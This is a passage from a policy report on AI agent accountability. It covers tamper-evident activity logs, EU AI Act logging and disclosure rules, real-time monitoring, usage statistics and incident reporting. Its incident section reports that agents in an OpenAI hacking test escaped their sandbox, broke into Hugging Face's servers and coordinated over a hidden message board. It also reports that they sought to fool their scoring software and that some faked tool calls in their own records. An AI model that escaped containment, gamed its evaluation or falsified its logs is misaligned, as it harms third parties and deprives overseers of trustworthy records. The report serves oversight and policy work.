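3. It writes that hash into record 2, then hashes the whole of record 2, including the hash it has just added, and writes the result into record 3. It continues in this way to record 68.
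4. In record 68, it also stores a single hash computed from all the hashes in the chain.
5. An auditor later repeats the calculation from record 1. If a result differs from the hash in the next record, somebody has changed the log or damage has occurred at that point.

If the start-up later changes "none requested" in record 66 to "approved by Ana", the hash of record 66 will no longer match the one in record 67. If the start-up updates the hash in record 67, the hash of record 67 will no longer match the one in record 68.

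But the start-up can recalculate the rest of the chain, which Sharif estimates would take about a tenth of a millisecond per record. The auditor can detect the change only with a hash from the original chain that the start-up couldn't replace. Sharif therefore recommends storing the final hash of each session in a separate system that accepts additions but no changes. Signing the records would stop a separate storage company from altering them unnoticed, but the start-up has its own signing key and could sign the altered version.

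The auditor can use an independent copy of the final hash to establish that nobody has altered the records since the start-up deposited it, but the records may still be incomplete or false. If the software never recorded one of the four requests to the airline, or recorded the wrong price, the chain would still pass every check. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for signatures, and warn that an agent in control of its own recording can omit or falsify entries. Their format has a field that names the recording tool separately from the agent, so a reader can at least judge whether the two were independent.

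Comparing logs between companies is a better test of completeness. If the airline has four requests with Ana's task identifier and the start-up has three, the start-up's log is missing one. This works only for steps that another company also recorded. Crashes also make missing records harder to detect. An agent that stops suddenly may never write its closing record, and Sharif's format lets monitoring software add one afterwards. A dishonest operator could delete the last few records and blame a crash, unless someone else had already stored a later hash.

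### Storage, sampling and risk

The cost of storage depends mainly on how much text each record contains. If 50 agents together produce 10,000 events an hour for six months (183 days), they generate 10,000 × 24 × 183, or about 43.9 million, events. Before compression, these take up about 176 GB at 4 kB each, or about 8.8 TB at 200 kB each. Sharif estimates that hash-only records take 0.5 to 2 kB each, which would reduce the total to between 22 and 88 GB.

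An event can reach 200 kB because each model call usually includes the earlier conversation. If every step of Ana's booking adds 5 kB, the fortieth call contains 200 kB. Storing each call in full takes 5 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) kB, or 4.1 MB, while storing only the new text takes 200 kB, about a twentieth as much.

Srikumar and Nguyen consider it impractical for a bank to keep and process everything its agents do. The more serious costs probably come from making the logs searchable, removing sensitive details and paying people to examine them, since storage alone seems affordable at this scale. At an assumed two US cents per gigabyte a month, storing 8.8 TB costs about $176 a month. A bank with 100 times as many events would pay about $17,600 a month, which is still modest for a large bank.

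Operators can reduce these costs by keeping only a sample. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of NetFlow, a protocol for recording network traffic, which operators may set to log one packet in 1,000. The same rate would reduce 43.9 million agent events to about 44,000. That might be enough to estimate how often agents use a particular tool, but it would leave only scattered events from individual bookings. Sampling whole tasks preserves the sequence of events but still misses rare faults. If 100 bookings go wrong in a year and the start-up keeps one task in 1,000, the chance that it keeps at least one of them is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%.

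Companies also need to sample the same tasks. If the start-up and the airline each keep a random 1%, only 0.01% of tasks will have records at both companies. They could avoid this by using the shared identifier to choose tasks, for instance by keeping every task whose number ends in 00.

Srikumar and Nguyen also suggest tiering, which means recording more where more could go wrong. They complain that companies currently decide what to monitor based on engineering budget instead of risk. With tiering, an agent that checks loan applications for compliance would need a fuller log than one that summarises meeting notes. The start-up could likewise keep everything about payments and little about searches.

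This makes sense for harm that a single action can cause, but it works poorly for harm that builds up across many agents. A price spiral, for example, could consist entirely of fare searches that are each harmless. A reasonable compromise is to keep a short record of every event and the full text of the riskier ones. In the example above, storing 5% of events in full at 200 kB each and the rest as 4 kB records would take about 0.6 TB instead of 8.8 TB.

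How long to keep the records is a separate choice. Chan and colleagues note that harm may appear after an agent has stopped running. They add that its user may start a new agent with the same memory, in which case an investigator would need both agents' logs. Bias in a hiring agent might take years of decisions to detect. Birkholz and colleagues recommend keeping logs for at least 12 months, which matches the payment-card industry's rule. They say US federal cloud rules require 12 months in active storage and a further 18 in an archive.

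### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires logging only for "high-risk" systems. These include systems used in certain regulated products, often as safety components, and those for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, education and credit scoring. The requirement would cover an agent that screens job applicants, but probably not Ana's travel agent.

The Act also defines the parties differently from Chan and colleagues. A "provider" is a company that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A "deployer" is anyone who uses the system under their own authority. If an employer subscribes to a hiring agent that a software company built and runs, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer.

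Article 12 concerns the system's design, which is the provider's responsibility. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, help the provider monitor the system after sale, and help the deployer monitor its operation. The article prescribes no format and doesn't mention prompts or tool requests. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as facial recognition. These systems must record when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. Sharif's draft misleadingly presents the biometric list as a general requirement and the minimum storage period as part of Article 12.

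Article 19 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal, requires providers to keep automatically generated logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explains that Article 26(6) places a similar duty on deployers, with the same minimum. Both duties cover only logs under the company's own control. With a hiring agent, for example, the software company might hold the model calls while the employer holds its recruiters' approvals. A job board that the agent searched would have no duty under either article unless it was itself a provider or deployer, so the Act doesn't guarantee that anyone could combine all the records.

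None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products. The amendment also lets the European Commission limit some requirements, including those in Articles 12 and 19, for systems in regulated products where other EU product law gives equivalent protection.

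If a company has put at least one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date, it can keep supplying that type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. It is unclear how this will apply to agents, whose models and tools change often. A new model might count as a significant change, which would bring the system under the Act.

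General-purpose agents are also hard to classify because the Annex III categories depend on intended use. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes draft Commission guidelines from May 2026 that would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer alone would not be enough if the other materials showed that high-risk uses were feasible and foreseeable. A business that turned a general agent into a hiring agent could also become the provider, and would then owe the duties in Articles 12 and 19.

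### Agreements to keep no logs, and personal data

Many business customers would prefer the AI company to keep nothing. In 2024, Chan and colleagues found that some cloud companies offered language models without logging inputs or outputs. Some still checked for abuse as requests arrived, which requires no stored log. Google's "no logging" option still kept logs for 72 hours. Other terms let customers delete the provider's logs after a certain time or keep their data within their own cloud account.

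If the start-up had such an agreement, it could still keep its own log, but the AI company would have no record to check it against. That matters most for the 27 model calls in which the agent only planned or compared fares, since no tool provider saw them. Similar terms could also shift the duty to keep logs under the EU AI Act. If the seller of a hiring agent left every log in the employer's cloud account, the seller might control few logs itself, and the duty would fall mostly on the employer.

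Privacy law can also limit what companies keep. Chan and colleagues note that logs may count as personal data, for example when an agent can access files about identifiable people. The log of Ana's booking would contain her travel plans and, through her calendar, probably the names of colleagues who had never used the agent. The Digital Omnibus, whose text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), leaves EU data-protection law in force. Article 19 makes its six-month minimum subject to that law. A company that stored every prompt would therefore probably need a better justification than the Act's general duty to keep logs.

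Birkholz and colleagues warn that tool requests may contain passwords and that a model's reasoning may include guesses about a user's health or politics. They recommend removing common kinds of sensitive text and recording only the types of entry a company needs. They also suggest storing personal data apart from the rest of the log and deleting it automatically once any required retention period ends.

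Deletion conflicts with hash chaining, because removing one record breaks the link to the next. If someone used their legal right to have their data erased, Sharif's format would replace the record with a "tombstone" that keeps its number, time and original hash. An auditor could still check the links on either side, but not what the record had contained, so a company could misuse an erasure request to hide an embarrassing entry.

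Hashed data can also be recovered by guessing when there are few possible values. There are only about 30,000 possible prices below 300 euros, so someone with a hash of only Ana's fare could try them all in well under a second. Sharif accepts that hashed records may still contain personal data and would give companies 30 days to replace them after an erasure request.

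## Real-time monitoring and disclosure of agent use

A log could help the start-up find out why its agent bought Ana an October flight when she had asked for one in May. Real-time monitoring, such as a check just before the payment, might have stopped the purchase. People often confuse this monitoring with two kinds of disclosure: telling a counterparty that it is dealing with an agent, and publishing figures on how much people use agents. A company can do any of the three without the others.

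| | Information collected | Speed | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time monitoring | The action an agent is about to take, and perhaps a few running totals | Before the action or within seconds | The deployer, sometimes a tool provider |
| Counterparty disclosure | The fact that an agent is involved | At the start of the interaction | The person or website dealing with the agent |
| Published usage counts | Totals of users, tasks, calls, downloads or web requests | Weeks or months later | The public, including researchers and regulators |

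### Checks while the agent acts

Software has to do most of the monitoring, because agents act too fast and too often for people to review every step. For Ana's payment, it could work like this:

1. The model replies with an instruction to pay €284.60 for a flight on 5 October.
2. Before the scaffolding contacts the payment company, a monitoring program compares the instruction with Ana's request and the agent's permissions.
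3. The price is under €300, so the instruction passes that rule. The month is wrong, so it fails another.
4. The scaffolding holds the payment and asks Ana to confirm the dates.
5. Once she has answered, the program discards the text.

The last step is possible because the program needs the text only while it makes its decision. Chan and colleagues compare this to a messaging app whose filter deletes a harmful message without keeping anyone's chat history. A business that wants the AI company to store nothing can therefore still accept monitoring. Some rules need a little stored data. If Ana's agent tried to pay for the same flight twice, each payment would be under €300, and only the total of €569.20 would exceed her limit. To catch this, the program could store only the running total.

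However, if the start-up never wrote a rule about dates, the payment goes through and leaves nothing to examine. Chan and colleagues think monitoring works best for clear rules, such as limits on tools and spending or a ban on sending out sensitive data, though it can also flag unusual behaviour. They would also flag agents that gain a lot of influence, for instance by starting many sub-agents or using a lot of computing power. The deployer could pause such an agent and confirm the user's approval before letting it continue, much as a bank suspends an account when it suspects fraud.

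False alarms limit how much a monitor can usefully stop. Suppose the start-up handles 10,000 bookings a day with 12 tool requests each, and its monitor wrongly flags one request in 1,000. That makes 120 false alarms a day. If one booking in 10,000 is wrong, fewer than one alarm in 100 is genuine, and the staff will probably approve flagged requests without checking them. Monitoring only the payments would cut the false alarms to ten a day, but the monitor would miss a leak of Ana's calendar.

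Users watch their agents too, though less on more complex tasks. Anthropic estimated that a person was involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because the model that classified the calls sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none. It becomes less practical for a person to approve each step as the number of steps grows, so automated checks matter most on long tasks.

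### Patterns that need pooled data

A monitor at one company can flag only what looks wrong in the data that company sees. One agent moving money quickly between accounts may be doing its job, but a vast number doing the same could crash a market or a server. Chan and colleagues suggest that a monitoring system could combine information from many agents and issue an alert when a measure of their joint activity passes a threshold.

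Pooling data from many banks can reveal a rise in withdrawals that would look like chance at any single bank. Suppose agents normally make 40 withdrawals an hour at each of 50 banks. If the withdrawals are independent, the hourly number at one bank has a standard deviation of about √40, or 6.3. Now suppose a rumour raises the number to 50 at every bank. That is only 1.6 standard deviations above normal, and a number that high occurs by chance at each bank in about one hour in fifteen. But the total across all the banks has risen from 2,000 to 2,500. The standard deviation of the total is √2,000, or about 45, so the rise is 11 standard deviations and almost certainly not chance.

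Somebody who received one number an hour from each bank could spot this without seeing any customer's records. But the banks would have to know which withdrawals came from agents. If each bank also handles 10,000 withdrawals an hour by people and can't separate the two, the pooled standard deviation is about 710, and an extra 500 withdrawals can't be distinguished from normal variation. This seems to be one of the better arguments for agent identifiers, even ones that only show that the user is an agent.

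Price collusion is harder to detect. Chan and colleagues suggest looking for correlated price movements, which requires prices from at least two sellers. But prices can also move together without collusion, as when two airlines' pricing agents both raise fares because fuel became more expensive. A correlation is therefore only a reason to investigate. The investigator would then want the agents' messages and the sellers' costs, which hourly totals don't contain.

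The EU regulators who might run a real-time monitoring system are poorly placed to do so. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act relies on intermittent oversight, which doesn't give regulators the tools to oversee agents effectively or intervene in what they do.

### Telling the other side

Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with an AI. The duty covers systems of any risk level, except some law-enforcement systems and cases where the fact would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. It has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus postponed the logging duties for high-risk systems but did not change this date.

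If Ana's agent phoned an insurer in Lisbon, Article 50(1) would require the start-up to make sure that the employee who answered knew the caller was an AI agent. The airline doesn't get this protection when the agent uses its website, because the agent isn't interacting with a person there. All 12 tool requests in Ana's booking went to software, so Article 50(1) would not have required the agent to disclose itself to anyone but Ana.

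California's bot disclosure law, as enacted in 2018, is narrower than the EU rule. It forbids people to use a bot online to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity, if they do so to deceive that person about the content of the communication and thereby encourage a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly and conspicuously discloses the bot is not liable. The law applies to whoever uses the bot, while the EU rule applies to the provider. Using an agent that never mentions what it is, without intending to deceive anyone, would probably be lawful in California but could put the agent's provider in breach in Europe.

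Neither law requires a company to report how many such conversations its agents have, so a regulator can't use these disclosures to measure agent use.

Disclosure to websites remains largely voluntary. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* describes a list of "signed agents", which Cloudflare recognises by their Web Bot Auth signatures. Operators apply to join, and Cloudflare's larger customers can then set a single rule covering every agent on the list. The airline could learn more from this than from Article 50 disclosures, but only about agents whose operators chose to apply. Staufer and colleagues' survey found no documented practice of default disclosure for 21 of 30 prominent agents, which suggests that many operators haven't made disclosure a priority.

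### One booking in five different counts

Anyone who publishes a figure for agent use has to choose a unit. Ana's single purchase gives very different numbers:

| Who counts | Unit | Ana's booking |
|---|---|---|
| The start-up or the payment company | Completed purchase | 1 |
| The airline | Request to its website | 4 |
| A researcher with the start-up's log | Tool request | 12, or 13 with the payment |
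| The AI company | Model call | 40 |
| A researcher who tracks downloads of agent tools | Installation | Usually 0 |

The last figure is zero because the start-up would install a tool once and then use it for thousands of bookings, if it used a public tool at all.

Real products show a similar spread. *AgentLogs* (2026), a dataset of coding agents' work on the software-hosting site GitHub, contains 28.5 million tool calls, an average of 45.6 per session with a usable log. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (2026) examines one research product in which the application issued over 89% of the classified model calls, without a new message from the user. Counting users' messages would miss most of that product's activity.

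The choice of unit also changes agents' apparent share of a market. Suppose agents make 1,000 of an airline's 10,000 bookings, using four requests per booking, and people make the rest, using 30 requests per booking. Agents then account for 10% of bookings but only 1.5% of requests. Other units can make agents' share look larger. Johnston and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of OpenAI's active individual users had used Codex in the previous 28 days, yet Codex produced 16.5% of those users' output tokens, the small units of text that models generate. Among users in organisations, the figures were 17.3% and 63.3%.

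The line between agents and chatbots is uncertain. In one week in June 2026, 60.3% of exchanges in Codex used at least one outside tool, compared with 21.9% in ChatGPT. Measuring agent use by counting Codex users therefore includes some plain conversation and misses agent use in ChatGPT.

### What the published counts measure

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published the widest of these counts, which covers agents' tools. Stein used a language model to narrow 73,338 possible packages of tools ("servers") from GitHub and a registry called Smithery to 19,388 genuine ones, containing 177,436 tools. The model then sorted the tools by whether they read data, analyse it or change something, and 14 human reviewers agreed with its labels 81% of the time. Between January 2025 and February 2026, the number of public tools grew 36-fold, and downloads rose from 80,000 to 14 million.

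The download figures cover only 3,854 of the servers and leave out private tools, tools that run on a remote machine, and the ready-made connectors inside products such as Claude's chat app. Stein also had to assume that one installation of a server meant one use of every tool on it. If a server has nine tools that read files and one that deletes them, each download counts as nine uses for reading and one for deleting, whatever the agent did. Thirteen servers account for 79% of the downloads from one of the two sources, so a few wrong labels could noticeably shift the totals. The share of tools that change something probably did rise sharply, since the rise also appears among tools from registered companies, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

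**Actions.** Anthropic came closer to measuring what agents do by sampling almost a million tool calls. It estimated that 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that only 0.8% were irreversible actions. Because the 0.8% is a share of calls, it can understate how many tasks include an irreversible action. In Ana's booking, the payment is only one of 13 calls, but every successful booking includes one. If tasks on Anthropic's interface needed as many calls as the average session in *AgentLogs*, 0.8% would come to about one irreversible action for every three tasks. This is only an illustration, since the two groups of users differ. A regulator would want the figure per task, which Anthropic can't calculate without joining calls into sessions.

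Sampling by call also gives more weight to long tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. If people gave agents equal numbers of coding tasks and bookings, and each coding task took 100 calls while each booking took 12, coding would make up 89% of the sample. The study leaves out other developers' models, and it hides any activity that only a few customers do, which could include some of the most dangerous uses.

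Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) avoids having to join separate calls by using whole sessions from Claude Code. It covers about 400,000 sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four exchanges, and each user message set off about ten actions on average. Anthropic also compared its model's reading of the sessions with automatic telemetry, which recorded code changes in over 90% of the sessions labelled as writing or changing code. But the study excludes agents that run without a person taking part. Anthropic says these account for "a substantial share of activity", and they are presumably the agents that outsiders most need to know about.

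Companies that handle traffic between agents and websites can observe many developers' agents at once. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* reports that more than half of internet traffic is now non-human, and describes this as "agent traffic" passing a threshold. But non-human traffic is a much larger category than agent traffic, and includes crawlers, which are programs that copy web pages in bulk. Training AI models accounted for 52% of requests from crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare could identify. In its review of 2025, Cloudflare put AI bots other than Google's main crawler at 4.2% of requests for web pages.

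HUMAN Security, a security company that separates agents from crawlers, found that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew by 7,851% in a year, as Fortune (2026) reported. That growth started from close to zero, and *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* notes that agents remained a tiny percentage of the more than one quadrillion interactions in HUMAN's 2025 data. Over 95% of the AI-driven traffic involved shopping, media or travel, though that may partly reflect which businesses buy protection against bots. Web traffic data also leaves out agents editing files on their users' own computers.

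That blind spot helps explain why the sources differ on what agents are used for. Software development accounts for 90% of the downloads in Stein's study and nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many companies' models, programming made up 58% of tokens, according to a study that Stein cites. Software is very likely the largest use, but these figures don't show whether it makes up half of agent activity or nine-tenths.

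### Connecting use to harm

A government can learn little from a rise in bookings made by AI agents unless it knows how many go wrong. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, proposed that governments connect information on which industries build on which models, how people use the resulting applications, and what incidents and wider effects follow. They also wanted governments to tie the results to specific remedies, as the US Food and Drug Administration does when it combines doctors' reports with data on whole populations and then changes a drug's warning label or withdraws the drug.

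In the case of the misread dates, complaints alone would show a few hundred angry travellers. Application data would show how many bookings agents had made, the exposure data needed to calculate an error rate. Integration data would show that the affected travel companies all rented the same model. A regulator would need all three to see that one update had caused the errors and ask the AI company to reverse it.

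Under the proposal, governments would prioritise incident reporting, set up ways to obtain data, start requesting specific figures while hiring people to analyse them, and support technical measures such as agent identifiers and logs. Stein and colleagues suggest figures such as model use by industry and region, how often applications use tools, and the number of requests refused and accounts closed for misuse. They note drawbacks for most of these. For example, a developer that has to publish its misuse figures gains a reason to detect less misuse.

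Governments could ask companies for the data or compel them to provide it. The UK's Office for National Statistics already receives aggregated data from payment companies, and under the Digital Economy Act 2017 it can require businesses to answer surveys. Compulsion works only if the government knows which figures to ask for. Stein and colleagues see voluntary cooperation as less heavy-handed and more flexible, but warn that the companies that cooperate may not be typical.

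The UK has since tried part of this. Stein's later study of agent tools is part of an ongoing collaboration between the AI Security Institute and the Bank of England, which wants early warning of agents that move money. The number of public servers with payment tools rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Public tools can also give useful notice of official ones. An unofficial tool for Google Calendar appeared in December 2024, four months before Anthropic added its own and eight months before OpenAI did. Stein recommends using such counts to decide where to look, then interviewing companies and requesting usage data.

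The method may stop working as agents increasingly use general tools such as web browsers, because a browser's download count doesn't show whether agents are using it to book flights or empty bank accounts. Stein also expects the counts to lose their value if agents start building their own tools as they need them. Coding agents had already helped write 62% of the new servers published in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025.

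This work still lacks the connection to incidents that was the main point of the 2024 proposal, since Stein's study doesn't measure harm directly. The developers' studies can't fill the gap, because each company chooses its own units and has commercial reasons to keep the details private. OpenAI reports users and tokens while Anthropic reports tool calls and sessions, so a government can't add their figures together. Stein and colleagues suggest measuring the volume of model use under each standard industry code, which would at least have both companies report the same thing. They would also need to report a count of completed tasks. Otherwise, an industry whose agents take 40 calls to book a flight would look ten times as dependent on AI as one whose agents take four.

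## Incident reporting

Usage figures don't show how many bookings by agents go wrong, so a regulator also needs incident reports. If Ana asks her agent for a flight in May and it buys one for October, that is an incident. If a monitor holds the payment and Ana corrects the date, that is a near miss, which has the same cause but no loss.

### The parts of a reporting scheme

A reporting scheme has to specify who must report. For Ana's ticket, that could be the start-up that runs the agent, the AI company that supplies the model, or the airline that receives her complaint. Requiring only the AI company to report would achieve little here, because it may never hear about the complaint.

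The designer also has to choose what triggers a report. One wasted fare of €284.60 doesn't warrant a government's attention, but 5,000 of them caused by one faulty model update might. If those fares are spread over 500 travel companies, though, no single company knows that the total has passed the reporting threshold.

A reporting deadline needs a starting point. This could be when the event happens, when somebody notices it, or when a company realises that its own agent was responsible, and these dates can be weeks apart.

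The remaining choices concern what happens after an incident is reported. The reporter may have to keep evidence, such as the activity logs from the booking, because a regulator can't check the company's account without them. The company, a regulator or an outside body may investigate. The findings may then be published in full, published as an anonymous summary or kept confidential.

### Who noticed the breach of Hugging Face

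The best test of these choices so far is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym on its own systems to measure how well several of its models could hack. Agents escaped the sealed-off test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Most of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

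Hugging Face, the victim of the intrusion, was the first to report it, in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. The disclosure describes how the company's automated analysis of its security records flagged the intrusion. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events and had informed law enforcement. It could tell that an AI agent system was responsible, but not which model the agents used or whose they were.

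OpenAI had the records that could answer this, but didn't yet know they were relevant. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert about its own systems led OpenAI to investigate. On 20 July, according to its technical report, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account in its own investigation. OpenAI announced its involvement the next day.

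The two companies found the connection by comparing records, much as an investigator would match the start-up's log to the airline's. They did this without using an agent identifier, which probably wouldn't have helped, since agents that break into a system are unlikely to identify themselves properly.

OpenAI had also had earlier warnings:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
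| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July response did not grasp the significance of the message board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents and their message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
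| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity had brought down an internal service | OpenAI shut out the agents and rebuilt the service; testing resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI stopped the test and linked its agents to the breach the next day |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some could have prompted an earlier response. The 27 June alert is the most telling because the responders correctly identified what the agents were doing but had no rule under which it was serious enough to stop the test or tell anyone outside the team.

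### What METR was given and what it found

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an investigation at OpenAI by two outside groups: METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and private reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. The investigators took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the data.

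They found that roughly 1,200 agents, all supposed to work in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they were looking for a way to fool the software that would score them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check they were worried about.

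Hugging Face could not have found this motive in its own records. Its later timeline covers about 17,600 recovered actions, enough to establish what happened on its servers, but the reasons were in OpenAI's transcripts. This is a strong argument for requiring the company that runs an agent to preserve its records even when the harm occurs elsewhere.

On their first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out what was missing, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected because the agent had used the message board. Wijk and colleagues say they significantly expanded and revised their report as a result. If OpenAI had stopped at the two days originally planned, the public would have a less complete and less accurate account, and would have had trouble recognizing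 its gaps and errors.

Even the larger set had defects that matter for anyone who plans to rely on activity logs:

- The transcripts gave start and end times but no times for individual actions, which the investigators had to reconstruct.
- Most transcripts lacked a little of the agent's activity. The investigators estimate that they had a bit over 90% of what the agents did on the message board.
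- Just over 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that the agents had deliberately faked. The fakes they found were small tests and easy to spot, but the investigators can't rule out better ones.
- There was far too much text for people to read. The investigators delegated much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They caught several of its errors and saw no deliberate lies, though they aren't confident that they would have noticed any.

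The agreement with OpenAI left larger gaps. It covered seven questions about the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July. It excluded the first message boards in May, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and whether they had used the same message board to attack anyone else. It also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and whether its response was adequate. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, although the investigators say that every omission important to their conclusions is noted.

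Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group, told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that it remained an open question what OpenAI knew and when. That seems fair, because the investigation is good evidence of what the agents did and why, but almost no evidence of whether the company acted properly. The Decoder reported METR's estimate that a review that also traced the causes in training could take weeks or months.

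Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions. Any investigator who depends on an invitation has this problem, which legal powers to investigate would largely remove.

### The breach under three laws

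California, New York and Illinois have each included incident reporting in a law on the most advanced AI models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The EU has its own rules. The table compares the New York bill, as it stood in 2025, with the two laws discussed most in connection with the breach.

| | California, SB 53 | EU AI Act, Article 55 | New York, RAISE bill of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
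| Who must report | Developers of frontier models | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones | Large developers of frontier models |
| Trigger | A "critical safety incident", in most cases one that has caused death, injury or catastrophic damage | A "serious incident", such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | A critical harm, or certain events that show an increased risk of one |
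| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | "Without undue delay" | 72 hours after learning of the incident |
| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | State authorities |

An official from California's Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53, Mission Local reported. The text of the law supports this. Three of its four categories of incident require actual harm: injury or death after somebody steals or tampers with a model, injury or death after a developer loses control of one, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law limits to events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people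 or cause over $1 billion in damage. Nobody was hurt in the breach, and no one has suggested losses on that scale.

The fourth category comes closer. It covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. It excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it, but ExploitGym tests hacking, and some of the agents faked parts of their own records. The official spoke 16 days before Wijk and colleagues published that finding. However, Greenblatt (2026) wrote in a summary of the investigation that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, as opposed to the scoring software, so the official's reading is probably still right.

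To reduce opposition, lawmakers raised the threshold for some categories, limiting them to incidents that actually cause harm (California Assembly committee analysis, 2025). OpenAI opposed SB 53 at the time but asked the state to strengthen it after the breach (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

The public might have learned little even from a report that met the threshold. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains that the reports are exempt from public-records requests and that the state publishes an anonymised summary once a year. The guide also says that California can accept compliance with a federal reporting standard in place of its own. Members of the public can also file reports under SB 53, so Hugging Face could in principle have filed one, but only for an event that counted as critical.

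**The European Union.** OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) doubts that the EU AI Act required it. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

The Act's text could support either view. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, which seems to describe the model behind about 95% of the agents. The other 5% or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released. Whether 5% of the agents is enough may depend on what they did. According to OpenAI's technical report, some of them ran code on Hugging Face's servers and copied private data.

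The definition in Article 3(49) includes serious harm to property, but it isn't obvious that stolen credentials and compromised servers qualify. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, notes that the Act leaves many of the definition's terms vague or undefined.

A company unsure whether to report an incident has some reason to do so, because the European Commission has made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that, according to a Commission spokesperson, OpenAI filed no formal report on a separate incident known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew about the case and was in contact with the company.

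In October the AI Office sent formal information requests to OpenAI, and to Anthropic over a model that had gained access to three outside organisations. It had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Such requests may matter more than the reporting duty in unclear cases, but the AI Office can send them only once it knows something has happened.

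**New York.** The RAISE bill would have been the most likely of the three to cover the breach. In September 2025, San Francisco Public Press contrasted it with California's SB 53 because it required reports even where there was only a potential for serious harm. The bill's list of warning events included a model acting on its own in ways no user had asked for. The governor and lawmakers then agreed on changes that brought the act closer to California's, so the final trigger may be narrower. The act's 72-hour reporting limit is much shorter than California's. If OpenAI learned of the incident on 20 July, it would have had until 23 July to report it in New York and until 4 August in California.

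### Near misses and the SAFE proposal

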